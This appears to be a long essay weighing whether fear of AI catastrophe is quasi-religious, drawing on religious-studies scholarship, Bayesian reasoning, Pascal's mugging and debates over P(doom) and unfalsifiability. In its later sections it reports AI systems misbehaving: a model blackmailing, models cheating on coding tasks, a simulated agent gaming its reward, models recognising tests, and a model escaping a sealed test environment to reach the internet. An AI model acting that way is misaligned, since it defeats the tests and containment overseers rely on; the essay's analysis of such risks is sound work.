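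- **Rationalism:** when a deductive proof or argument supports it.
- **Empiricism:** when people have directly perceived the thing in question.
- **Fideism:** even when there is no evidence for it, or hard evidence against it.

They applied these views to the claim that the Singularity will arrive within about a century. They argued that the abstract arguments for it fail and that what people can observe counts against it. For example, "a sharp toddler of today makes a mockery of any computing machine" that tries to hold a conversation. They concluded that believers are fideists, and that fideism may be acceptable in religion but not in science or engineering.

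Their full paper followed in 2012. They held that believers in the Singularity were fideists whether or not it ever happened, so even a correct prediction would have been unreasonable. The paper did not predict that the Singularity would never happen.

The Bringsjords' evidence about toddlers is out of date, since language models now converse fluently on far more subjects than any toddler can. By their own empirical standard, this removes one of their main reasons for doubt, although fluent conversation is still far from an intelligence explosion.

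The word "fideist" was also wrong for many of the people they had in mind. In *[LINK] Charlie Stross*, a discussion on LessWrong, a commenter pointed out that the Bringsjords acknowledged arguments for the Singularity and promised to debunk them. Someone who relies on a bad argument is mistaken, but isn't a fideist, because a fideist believes without argument. If the arguments fail, the useful response is to show where.

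Their standards are also too strict for forecasts. A seismologist who expects a major earthquake on a particular fault within a century bases her probability on measurements, a theory and a record of earlier earthquakes, though she can neither prove nor perceive the event. The Bringsjords showed in 2012 that human-level AI is not certain, because human minds might be able to do things that no ordinary computer can. But an uncertain claim can still have good evidence behind it, and someone who sees a one-in-ten chance of disaster already has a reason to want precautions.

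### What scholars of religion have studied

Some scholars have examined the resemblance closely without using it to refute anyone. The best known is Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identified three main elements in early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world: alienation from the present world, desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. He found all three in popular science books about robots and AI.

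Geraci's main modern texts were two books each by Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, published between 1988 and 2005. He compared them with ancient works such as the Book of Revelation, 1 Enoch and the letters of Paul, as he explains in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010). Moravec and Kurzweil complain that human beings learn slowly, forget quickly and die. They expect people to escape these limits by copying their minds into machines, and they think technological evolution makes this inevitable, much as the ancient writers trusted in God's plan. Kurzweil called his work a "spiritual quest". For his book *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci interviewed roboticists, AI researchers and devotees of the online world Second Life.

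Geraci thinks these promises are important "whether or not they are plausible", because they influence public debate and research funding. In the programme for CenSAMM's 2018 *Conference on Artificial Intelligence and the Apocalypse*, he wrote that whether the engineers will succeed "is beside the point". A critic who cites him as proof that the predictions are false therefore claims more than Geraci does. The writers he mainly studies also welcome the machines, so his parallels fit the hope of immortality much better than the fear of extinction.

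Beth Singler, who also spoke at the conference, has studied that fear more directly, through fieldwork among online communities, technologists and religious believers. At a two-day meeting of transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limitations, she heard speakers look forward to the end of suffering. Her example of despair came from the online community LessWrong. She argues that anxiety lies behind both the hope and the fear, according to *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019).

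Her most striking example is a thought experiment called Roko's Basilisk, which a LessWrong user posted in 2010. He imagined a future superintelligence so devoted to human welfare that it would punish anyone who had known it was possible and had not helped to build it, perhaps by simulating them and tormenting them forever. Just hearing the idea would therefore put a person in danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the site's founder, banned discussion of it and said it had caused some readers psychological damage. The resemblance to hell is obvious, and forum members noticed it. But the Basilisk punishes people for failing to help, whereas Bostrom's paperclip maximiser would act without regard to what anyone deserves, so his argument could succeed even if the Basilisk were nonsense.

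Singler also suggested that unease at finding a mind in an unexpected place could be "a precautionary survival mechanism". If she is right, the fear may be like a fear of heights, which is often useful and sometimes excessive. Its psychological origin would not show whether it is useful or excessive in the case of AI.

*The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a later chapter (Singler and Watts, 2024), describes AI as a millenarian project because its ultimate goal, human-level general intelligence, "always seems to be in the future". The same is true of any unfinished project. Measuring what the machines can do is a better way to tell whether the goal is getting closer.

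### The missing premise

As an argument against the fear, the comparison looks like this:

1. The belief that AI could destroy humanity resembles religious belief in some respect.
2. Beliefs that resemble religion in that respect are probably false or poorly supported.
3. The belief that AI could destroy humanity is therefore probably false or poorly supported.

The critics mostly argue for premise 1, which is often true. Premise 2 is much harder to defend, and how plausible it is depends on whether the resemblance is in what people believe, why they believe it, or how they behave as a group.

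Premise 2 also assumes that being like a religion is a fault, which a religious reader has no reason to accept. *Artificial General Intelligence as an Idol for Destruction* objects instead that people are worshipping the wrong thing. It then considers the possibility that a machine does come to exceed every human ability, and compares this to a cult that worships advanced aliens. If the aliens landed, the cult would have been right that they exist, but worshipping them might still be idolatry. The essay's reason for doubting that such a machine will arrive is that the human mind is not a mechanical device, a claim one can assess without considering anyone's religion.

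### When the stories are alike

Many well-founded fears resemble religious prophecies. Geraci and Robinson note that people commonly use the word "apocalypse" for nuclear war and environmental collapse. A full nuclear exchange would bring fire from the sky and suddenly destroy cities, and people have urged one another to act before it is too late. The missiles are real despite these similarities to prophecy.

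During the Cold War, some people also gave the nuclear danger an explicitly religious meaning. An extract from Geraci's work, published in ThePrint, describes American Christians who saw a world-ending conflict as necessary and justified because the Kingdom of God would follow it. Alongside this religious expectation, they held the correct belief, shared by atheists, that a war could kill hundreds of millions of people.

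An important difference in content is that destruction leads to a better world in the Jewish and Christian stories, while in the paperclip story nothing good follows and nobody is saved. An essay from the Social Science Research Council finds the religious pattern in techno-utopian writing too, where a period of upheaval has to come before the new Eden.

Even a closer match to religion would not settle whether the claim is true. A nuclear warning differs from a poor prophecy in the support behind it. The Panacea Society, an English religious group founded in 1919, sent people squares of linen to dip in tap water as a cure for every illness. A woman whom members believed to be God's daughter had supposedly breathed on the linen. Nobody has any reason to think the cure would work, and describing it in scientific language would not change that. Bostrom's steps at least describe how the harm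 could happen, so a critic can examine them one at a time.

### When religious feeling may be the cause

The comparison to religion is a more serious objection if religious feeling causes the belief. It then becomes a debunking argument, which commits the genetic fallacy unless critics can show that the feeling produced the reasons for the belief as well as the enthusiasm. *Future of AI 5* proposes such a cause, suggesting that an emerging faith in "many influential minds" explains otherwise puzzling debates about AI. This explanation could make sense of the debates and still be wrong.

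Geraci's comparison of cultures offers some evidence that religion influences popular visions of AI, which seem to vary with the local religion. In Japan, where Shinto and Buddhist ideas allow objects, including robots, a place in sacred life, people have welcomed robots without the Western story of escape from the body. He also found few similar ideas about AI in India. But his comparison is mainly about mind uploading and attitudes to robots, so it doesn't show that people who accept Bostrom's premises do so for religious reasons.

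In a 2016 survey of LessWrong users, 84% of those who answered a question about religion had no religious views, but only about 30% came from families without any. A critic might suspect that many of them had replaced a lost faith with a belief in AI risk, but most people in Western countries have some religious background, and people who dismiss AI risk grew up in the same culture. Cole-Turner (2012) cites polls in which roughly nine in ten Americans believed in God or a universal spirit. To support the debunking argument, researchers would have to show that people with a religious upbringing, or a stronger need for religious comfort, are more likely to fear AI after reading the same evidence.

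Psychologists have also proposed that people manage their fear of death by adopting beliefs that promise some kind of survival. This could plausibly explain why people want to upload their minds, but it less obviously explains why they believe a machine will soon kill everyone, since that belief offers little comfort.

A commentary from Religion News Service gives the critics an answer, arguing that some believers find the end of the world reassuring because they are on the side of the power that will bring it about. Predictions of doom also tend to be conditional, with some people spared if they are faithful, or if engineers align AI with human values. This could well describe someone who builds AI and enjoys warning about its power.

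It fits the most pessimistic people less well. In Horgan's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Yudkowsky said he did not see how any law he could reasonably decree would delay AI for very long. The "if" is also common outside religion. A doctor may tell a patient that he will probably avoid a heart attack if he stops smoking, and the doctor includes that condition because smoking affects the heart.

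Kurzweil's prediction of immortality is more open to debunking than Bostrom's warning of catastrophe, because Geraci can cite Kurzweil's own description of a spiritual quest. The critics have no comparable evidence about most people who fear extinction.

### When the group behaves like a sect

A group can behave like a religious sect even if its beliefs have nothing to do with God. Duncan (2026) argues this about the rationalists, the community that formed around Yudkowsky and LessWrong, in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*. Writing eight days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Duncan linked the community to salvation stories, abusive experiments and race science. He thinks this history matters because former members now want the public to trust them about AI.

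Duncan is right that a group's conduct affects how far its claims can be trusted, especially if doubters leave or stop speaking. Suppose 30 people in a group of 100 fear AI. If 60 of the other 70 leave because they are made unwelcome, 30 of the remaining 40 will fear AI. The share has risen from 30% to 75% although nobody has changed their mind or learned anything new, so an outsider would be wrong to take the 75% as a sign of strong evidence.

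There is some evidence on both sides about whether this has happened. Yudkowsky's ban on the Basilisk shows that a leader could close a discussion, though he was trying to stop people from spreading a frightening idea, not from doubting that AI was dangerous. But members of these communities have also often published criticism of their own beliefs. LessWrong users debated both Cegłowski's talk and the Bringsjords' abstract. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, which suggests that religious bias may influence the fear of AI, appeared on a forum for effective altruism. That movement tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and includes many people worried about AI. Public criticism doesn't show how members treat doubters in private, but a closed sect would be unlikely to allow it.

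The rationalist community's testimony also matters less than it once did. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had long careers outside that community before they changed their minds about AI risk, so a reader who distrusts every rationalist can still consider what these two say.

None of this affects the arguments themselves. Even if everyone on LessWrong had joined for companionship, a machine still couldn't finish a task after someone switched it off. In *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), the artist and researcher Dejan Grba combines the two kinds of criticism. He finds magical thinking, religiosity and fantasies of omnipotence in both hopeful and fearful speculation about AI. He also complains that scholars of existential risk focus on AI over calamities with more factual evidence behind them, although he accepts that the field is not monolithic and cites its internal critics.

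Bostrom treated power only as a means, so Grba misses the point, much as Pinker did, when he objects that a program would not make domination its "ultimate purpose". Grba's better objection is that nobody knows whether computation can reproduce human intelligence. This raises real doubt about a premise, but the objection becomes weaker as machines do more of the work that once required human intelligence.

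### The case for extra suspicion

A careful critic can claim only that the resemblance is a reason for suspicion, which is a much weaker claim than that the belief is false. Cegłowski wondered whether something about very clever minds makes them vulnerable to "religious conversion about AI risk". If people are unusually drawn to stories of doom and rescue, they will find arguments for such stories convincing more often than they should. A long chain of untested reasoning that ends in a familiar myth then deserves more suspicion than it would if its conclusion were dull.

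To use invented numbers, suppose a reader gives a strange claim a 10% chance of being true before hearing any argument for it. If it is true, there is a 90% chance that clever people will come up with a convincing argument. If it is false, and the subject is an ordinary one, the chance is only 10%. Hearing such an argument should raise her estimate to 50%. But suppose the claim resembles a myth that people love, so that clever people would find a convincing argument for it 45% of the time even if it were false. The same argument should then raise her estimate only to about 18%.

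This is the strongest use of the religious comparison, because it treats the resemblance only as a reason for caution. It doesn't justify dismissal, since an 18% chance of catastrophe would still be alarming. The size of the correction also depends on how strongly the myth attracts people, so critics still need evidence about what causes the belief. The correction applies to how convincing an argument feels. When a laboratory tests whether training gives a model unintended goals, the researchers' enjoyment of stories about the end of the world might affect how they read the results, but not how the model behaves. As researchers test more steps of the argument, the resemblance should count for less.

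*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* uses the comparison in this modest way. It compares the predictions of evangelical Christians, climate scientists and AI researchers, and accepts that people need a well-grounded assessment of the risks. It warns that "implicit religious narratives might warp our understanding". It concludes that Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written a book on existential risk, overemphasises the danger of AI relative to others such as climate change. This is a dispute about how to rank dangers, so a reader can agree with the essay without thinking that the danger from AI is imaginary.

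### The promise of paradise

Critics also use the comparison against people who expect AI to bring a golden age. Kahn (2026), in *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, describes hearing Elon Musk predict in an interview that "Money won't matter in 2036". Kahn first took this as an economic forecast from a very well-informed man, but then decided that it was a religious vision, like the prophecy that the lion will lie down with the lamb, and that Musk was selling it.

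The comparison to religion fits Musk's prediction better than Bostrom's argument, because Musk promises an age without want and gives a date for it. But it doesn't refute Musk either. Kahn's more useful objection is that there is "no particular reason" to expect AI to abolish money by 2036, and an economist could make the same objection without mentioning religion.

Andreessen's own view can be compared to religion too, since his essay calling AI risk a cult is titled "Why AI Will Save the World". A reader who rejected every claim that sounds like a religious promise would have to reject his as well.

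## May one reject an argument one cannot refute?

A reader who finds no flaw in Bostrom's argument may still decide not to believe it. This is often sensible, though it sounds closed-minded. Scott Alexander, one of the most prominent people warning about AI, has written one of the best defences of it.

### Learned helplessness

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (Scott, 2013), Scott Alexander argued that one may reject an argument one cannot refute. A friend in business had complained that job applicants lacked the basic skill of accepting the conclusion of a valid argument even when it is unpopular or inconvenient. Alexander came to think that people might have good reason to lack this skill.

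Psychologists use "learned helplessness" to mean giving up after repeated failure, and "epistemic" means having to do with knowledge. Here the failures were Alexander's own. In Cegłowski's retelling, Alexander as a young man read alternative histories by various cranks. Each convinced him completely until he read a rebuttal, which convinced him too. Then he noticed that the histories contradicted one another. If ten incompatible histories all convince a reader, at least nine of them are false, so his conviction is poor evidence that a history is true. Alexander concluded that he was too easily persuaded to trust his own judgement.

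Cegłowski recognised the problem. When he lived in Vermont, he used to drive home through dark forest listening to a late-night radio host interview conspiracy theorists. Sometimes he pulled over under a streetlight, sure that a UFO was about to abduct him. He says AI scenarios give him the same feeling.

In his 2016 talk he asks the audience to imagine a householder visited by people in robes and beads, who live in a remote compound and speak in unison. They believe that a UFO will arrive in two years and that humanity must prepare for the "Great Upbeaming". After an hour of questions, she cannot fault their case and has never believed anything so strongly. If she judges the claim by the merits of the arguments for it (the inside view), she should join them. If she considers the record of similar claims and the people who make them (the outside view), she should conclude that she is dealing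 with a cult and close the door.

Most people would close the door, and they would be right. Cegłowski appeals to experience but does not explain why experience should outweigh an argument that seems perfect. Probability theory offers an explanation.

### What a persuasive hour is worth

The rule for changing one's mind in response to evidence is simplest in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

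The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose that one in a thousand movements like the visitors' is right, so the odds start at 1 to 999. Clever, committed people can often make a good case for something false, so suppose also that an hour as convincing as this one is only three times as likely if the UFO is coming as if it isn't. The new odds are 3 to 999, a probability of about 0.3%. The householder may feel certain, but false claims also produce that feeling.

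Now suppose that an observatory with no connection to the movement reports an object on the predicted course, and that this report is a hundred times likelier if the visitors are right than if they are wrong. On its own, the report would raise the odds to 100 to 999, or about 9%. Together with the persuasive hour, it would raise the probability to about 23%. The report counts for much more than the visitors' eloquence because it would be unlikely if they were wrong.

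The ratio also depends on who is listening. An astronomer who can check the visitors' calculations learns more from the same hour, because a false argument is less likely to survive her checking. Learned helplessness is therefore reasonable outside one's expertise but not within it. If everyone applied it to every subject, nobody would find the errors in arguments or discover that a strange one was correct.

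This distrust of one's own judgment also applies to reassuring arguments. Someone who can't trust himself to judge the case for doom can't trust himself to judge Cegłowski's arguments about cats and emus either. He is left with whatever probability he started with, so the source of that probability matters a great deal.

### Sects or engineers?

Cegłowski chose to give his visitors robes and a compound. If they had been engineers with drawings of a cracked dam upstream, few people would think it wise to turn them away. The two stories put the warning in different reference classes, the sets of past cases used to judge a new one.

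Any record of human extinction warnings, whether from doomsday sects or anyone else, consists entirely of failures, because a correct prediction would have left nobody to write it down. Warnings of smaller disasters make a fairer comparison, and technical experts have a mixed record with those. The night before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in 1986, engineers at the company that made its boosters argued that the cold could make the rubber seals fail. Managers overruled them, and seven people died. But the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrongly predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the following decade.

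Suppose warnings by technical experts come true one time in ten. That figure is invented, like the others, but the table shows how much the choice of reference class matters.

| Reference class | Starting probability | After a persuasive argument (ratio 3) | After independent evidence (ratio 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doomsday sects | 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 9% |
| Unsure which applies | 1 in 20 | 14% | 84% |
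| Technical experts | 1 in 10 | 25% | 92% |

A reader who is unsure whether to class AI researchers with the experts or with the sects ends up with a figure much closer to the experts' than to the sects'. This uncertainty is therefore no reason to treat the researchers as a cult.

People also can't choose a warning's reference class by appearances alone. The booster engineers differed from a sect because they understood the seals, could explain how cold would affect them, and had seen damage on earlier flights. A listener has to examine some of the warning's content to find this out, so the outside view depends partly on the inside view. People who warn about AI include many who build it, and they can describe how the harm would come about. But they haven't seen a superintelligence misbehave, so they lack the kind of direct evidence the engineers had. Their warning therefore falls somewhere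 between the two classes, and moves closer to the engineers' as laboratory evidence accumulates.

The science writer Philip Ball would not defer to AI researchers as experts. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) complains that the media treat people in the industry as gurus although most of their predictions have been wrong. He cites Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, whose forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade dismays people who develop drugs.

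### The record of AI forecasts

The record of older forecasts supports Ball. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, collects dated forecasts that failed. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, expected that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. That same year, I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Marvin Minsky, another founder, said in 1970 that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away.

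The site has categories for failed forecasts and open ones but none for forecasts that came true, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it. It also includes some claims that were wrong only about the date. In 1958 Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took until 1997. They were badly wrong, but less wrong than anyone who concluded in 1968 that no computer would ever win.

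Recent forecasts, by contrast, have mostly underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of results. He found that the public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, while company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that anyone who had expected the leaders' six-month predictions to take between six and eighteen months would have done well.

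| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
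| AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Even the *AI 2027* scenario underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn. It projected a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion. But by an estimate Todd cites, events overall have moved only 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario.

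These results remove one easy reason for dismissal, that forecasts about AI always turn out to be hype. They also count against Ball's claim that working in the industry makes people less reliable, at least for short-term predictions of what AI can do. But 18 months is a short period, and Todd scored forecasts about abilities and money, not extinction. Forecasters who expected little effect on employment and economic output by now were right. Skill at predicting next year's test scores may not extend to predicting what a superintelligence would do.

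Valentine (2025), who takes the danger seriously, suggested in the LessWrong post *Consider chilling out in 2028* that if the situation in 2028 felt basically the same as in June 2025, people should stop and seriously reconsider their focus on doom. The post quotes a friend's comparison of talk about AI doom to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever while it is really looping. Valentine admits that "basically the same" is hard to define. Still, naming a date in advance makes it harder for a group to keep postponing the end without noticing, as doomsday sects are notorious for doing.

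### Huge stakes and tiny probabilities

A low probability does not settle what to do if the stakes are high enough. Cegłowski mocked this reasoning when he warned against multiplying enormous numbers by tiny probabilities.

The calculation he has in mind resembles one that Bostrom published in 2013, in a paper called *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. Bostrom supposed that the Earth could support a billion people for another billion years. At a hundred years per life, that makes 10¹⁶ future lives, or ten million billion. He then considered an action that lowers the risk of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻⁸:

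10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

The expected value is a hundred million lives, although the action will almost certainly make no difference. Bostrom considered 10¹⁶ conservative because it leaves out space settlements and minds that run on computers.

In 2007, Yudkowsky named the difficulty with such reasoning "Pascal's mugging," after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward is enough reason to believe in God. Bostrom turned it into a short dialogue in 2009. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back much more money the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger raises the offer. Suppose the wallet holds $100 and Pascal gives the man a one-in-a-trillion chance of being honest. If the mugger promises a thousand trillion dollars, the expected return is $1,000, and Pascal should apparently hand over the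 wallet.

Philosophers disagree about what has gone wrong. Perhaps a promise becomes less believable at least as fast as it grows. Perhaps people should ignore extremely small probabilities, or there is a limit to how much extra good a larger number can add. Whichever is right, Cegłowski is pointing to a real problem, and his opponents helped to describe it.

But the tiny number in Bostrom's calculation is how much one action reduces the risk, and the risk itself may be much larger. Suppose that 10,000 researchers together reduce the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9%. Each contributes, on average, one ten-thousandth of a percentage point. Each contribution alone resembles a Pascal's mugging, but together they remove a one-in-a-hundred chance of disaster. With about eight billion people alive, that saves 80 million lives in expectation, without counting anyone in the future. Similarly,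 votes together always decide an election, even though a single vote hardly ever does.

A better objection to the 2013 calculation is that nobody can tell whether so small an effect is good or bad. A safety project might also help companies build more powerful systems sooner. If the project is about as likely to raise the risk by a millionth of a percentage point as to lower it by that much, multiplying by 10¹⁶ only magnifies the uncertainty.

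The current dispute mostly concerns much larger probabilities. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Robbins (2026) reports Alexander's figure as 25% to 30% in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a parody in which Rand judges Alexander's exchange with Pinker. At 10%, the expected number of deaths among people now alive is about 800 million, so a critic has to show that the 10% is wrong.

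### Does "10%" measure anything?

Many critics reply that the 10% measures nothing and so cannot even be wrong. Pinker called such figures "moods with decimal points". The economist and broadcaster Tim Harford (2026) made the same complaint about P(doom), the usual shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe. He suggests in *The problem with P(doom)* that people make up a number when the considerations are too complicated to keep in their heads. Ball thinks that Hubinger spoke in good faith but that his estimate seems "plucked out of thin air, which is not how probabilities work".

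Some probabilities come from counting past cases, as Ball has in mind. An insurer can count how many houses burn down each year, and no such record exists for civilisations that build superintelligence. But people also assign probabilities to events that happen only once, such as a particular election or war. These probabilities measure the forecaster's confidence, and others can check them against a record of many forecasts. About one in ten of the events to which a good forecaster gives a 10% chance should happen.

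Forecasters often measure this with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one in ten events in a long series happens. Someone who says 10% each time averages 0.09, someone who says 0% averages 0.10, and someone who says 50% averages 0.25. The numbers in such a series carry information, even though each event is unique and each forecast is partly a matter of judgement.

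This answers the claim that probabilities for unique events are meaningless, but it does much less to support any particular estimate of extinction. Nobody has a record of extinction forecasts, and nobody would be left to score a correct one. Todd's results also show that a good record of forecasting geopolitics did not carry over to AI. An estimate such as Hubinger's is best read as a rough summary of one informed person's opinion, precise enough to distinguish "about one in ten" from "one in a million", but hardly 10% from 15%.

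People's figures may not all refer to the same outcome. Hubinger spoke of AI killing all humans within a decade, while the survey of researchers that Alexander (2026) cites in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* combined extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

Ball is therefore right to complain that nobody seemed curious how Hubinger arrived at his number. An estimate is more useful when its author shows the estimates behind it. For example, someone might estimate a 50% chance of superintelligence within ten years, a 40% chance that it would have dangerous goals, and a 50% chance that people would then fail to stop it, which multiply to 10%. These inputs are also judgements, but a critic can say which is too high and why.

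The objection also doesn't favour the sceptics, because if nobody can estimate the probability, nobody knows that it is low. Ball calls the danger an "apocalyptic fantasy", which would be unreasonable if he thought it had a one-in-five chance of happening. So he has made his own estimate but left out the number, which makes it harder to check.

### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

A claim is unfalsifiable if no possible observation would count against it. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) gives the most detailed argument that the case for AI existential risk is unfalsifiable. Its three writers are founders of Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs. They reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, because they think it comes closest to a standard statement of the case.

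Yudkowsky and Soares hold that present training methods give AI systems strange preferences that nobody intended, and that a powerful enough system would kill everyone as a side effect of acting on them. Barnett and colleagues ask for predictions about systems that already exist, and complain that the book offers parables instead. They don't demand an actual murderous superintelligence as proof. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee how easily developers would get language models to behave in a friendly way, and afterwards said their theory had always allowed for it. They therefore consider the method untestable in principle, rather than simply mistaken, and compare it to theology.

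Barnett and colleagues' best example is a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. She might be generous, or she might be planning to poison everyone. Both hypotheses fit what people see, but nobody should take the poisoning hypothesis seriously without specific evidence of a plot. They apply the same reasoning to the idea that AI systems that seem friendly are hiding hostile goals.

The example relies on long experience of people, very few of whom are poisoners, and nobody has comparable experience of powerful AI. The colleague could also have poisoned the office on any day, whereas current systems could not take over the world if they tried. S.K., who published a point-by-point reply on LessWrong, argues that a model unable to survive without people would gain nothing by attacking them. Its good behaviour now is therefore weaker evidence than the colleague's.

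Weaker evidence still counts, however. Suppose that a model with hidden hostile goals has a 90% chance of passing any one test. If the tests are independent, its chance of passing twenty is about 12%, while a harmless model would pass them all. A clean record should then multiply the odds that the model is harmless by about eight. S.K. points out that leading models can probably tell when someone is testing them. In that case the tests are not independent, and twenty passes might be worth little more than one. This is a good reason to design tests that models can't recognise.

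#### Strange goals or human ones?

The book's online appendix lists evidence from real systems, including a model that resorted to blackmail, a chatbot that praised Hitler, and models that cheated on programming tasks. Barnett and colleagues answer that these faults are rare and typically human, so they count against the idea of alien drives. S.K. replies that an ordinary, badly worded instruction from the developers was enough to make the chatbot praise Hitler, and that hardly any human would respond to it that way. S.K. also mentions a version of ChatGPT that became preoccupied with spirals, which is harder to explain as a human failing.

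A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues argued that the word "alien" was a distraction, because a superintelligent human's selfish preferences could be disastrous too. Another commenter objected that this was not the book's argument. Both have a point. If the behaviour of current models is merely human, Yudkowsky and Soares have overstated their case, but Bostrom's argument needs only a powerful system whose goals conflict with what people need.

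Barnett and colleagues also attack the book's comparison between training and evolution. Natural selection shaped people to have children, yet people invented contraception, and the book expects AI systems to depart similarly from their makers' purposes. Barnett and colleagues say that evolution can act only on genes, whereas training adjusts every connection in a network. They think a child's upbringing is a better comparison, since a person who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

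A forum commenter replied that developers choose a way of scoring the model's behaviour and a simple rule for adjusting the network, not the individual connections, and that they often find out by trial and error which scoring methods work. Close control over the network does little good if the score rewards the wrong thing.

In a 1998 experiment, for example, researchers trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle towards a goal. They rewarded it for moving closer but did not penalise it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles near its starting point. Another commenter cited the experiment to argue that Yudkowsky deserves no special credit for predicting such failures, since researchers knew of them before he wrote about them. That is fair, but the experiment also weakens the charge of unfalsifiability, because researchers have been able to observe this kind of failure for decades.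 Barnett and colleagues accept that it is among the most plausible future risks.

#### One attempt or many?

The remaining disagreement is about whether people will be able to correct their mistakes in time. Yudkowsky and Soares think developers will have only one attempt, because nobody can repair a superintelligence that has already killed everyone. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AI systems are like Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which could not wipe out humanity. They think developers can find and fix problems during that period, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

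Both sides can explain most of what has happened since. Ball describes how an OpenAI model escaped from a supposedly sealed test environment and reached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing data and models. He cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who stressed that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left a route to the internet. Barnett and colleagues could see this as the sort of mistake that companies learn from, while Yudkowsky and Soares could see it as another model doing something its developers had not intended.

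The two views' predictions differ clearly only for later systems. Optimists expect fixes to keep working as models become more capable, while pessimists expect that at some point the fixes will only teach models to hide the problem. This can be tested, but the decisive result might come too late to be useful. Barnett and colleagues are right to ask for evidence for the premises about how training shapes goals, because those premises are claims about the world. One forum commenter concluded that it is silly to demand empirical evidence when the argument is a logical one about the future, but logic can give a conclusion only as much support as its premises have.

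A bet would show how confident each side is, and two people in the same forum discussion tried to arrange one. The sceptic put the chance of human extinction this century at much less than 1%. The worried commenter would have to be paid first, since nobody could collect after extinction. They discussed having the sceptic pay $1,000 now and receive $2,000 at the end of 2034, adjusted for the growth of world share prices. The sceptic guessed a 25% chance of not being repaid for reasons unrelated to AI, far higher than the sceptic's estimate for extinction. The terms would suit a borrower who thought money would probably have stopped mattering by then. But money might stop mattering because AI had made everyone rich, so taking the bet would not show that the borrower expected to die.

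## Do hype and distraction explain the alarm?

Philip Ball accepts that Evan Hubinger's 10% was a sincere guess, but thinks so many people took it seriously because the AI industry had taught them to. He argued in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026) that Silicon Valley had spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. On this view, calling the invention dangerous also flatters its inventor.

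James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, had made a more political version of the argument in December 2025. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, he calls the prophecy of superintelligence "a strategy for power". In his account, the heads of AI companies warn of a catastrophe and present themselves as the only people responsible enough to prevent it. This, he argues, brings them money and protects them from democratic control, while the public forgets the Amazon warehouse worker whose movements an algorithm dictates.

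Explanations like these combine three claims:

- Companies spread the fear to sell their products.
- They use it to win regulation that suits them.
- It draws attention away from the harm AI does now.

Selling and lobbying are motives, while distraction is an effect that could occur even if everyone who raised the alarm were sincere. In October 2026, Alexander called all three explanations "clearly false", but the evidence is more mixed.

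### Does fear sell AI?

According to the sales theory, an AI clever enough to kill everyone must also be clever enough to do a customer's office work. O'Sullivan applies similar reasoning to investors, who may overlook a lack of steady profits if a company says it is building humanity's last invention. He cites Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI.

One test of the hype explanation is whether the people giving these warnings gave them before they had anything to sell. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, did. Alexander links to a 62-page record of a discussion between Amodei, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and Amodei did not work in technology. In a 2017 podcast, when he was an ordinary employee of OpenAI, Amodei worried about an arms race in which companies neglect safety.

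A sales motive therefore can't explain how Amodei came to hold this belief, though it might help explain why his company repeats it, since a sincere belief can also be good for business. Selection could also put frightened people in charge of AI companies, with no marketing plan involved. Among people who think AI is dangerous, only those willing to build it can end up running an AI company, and some may be willing because they think it is safest in careful hands.

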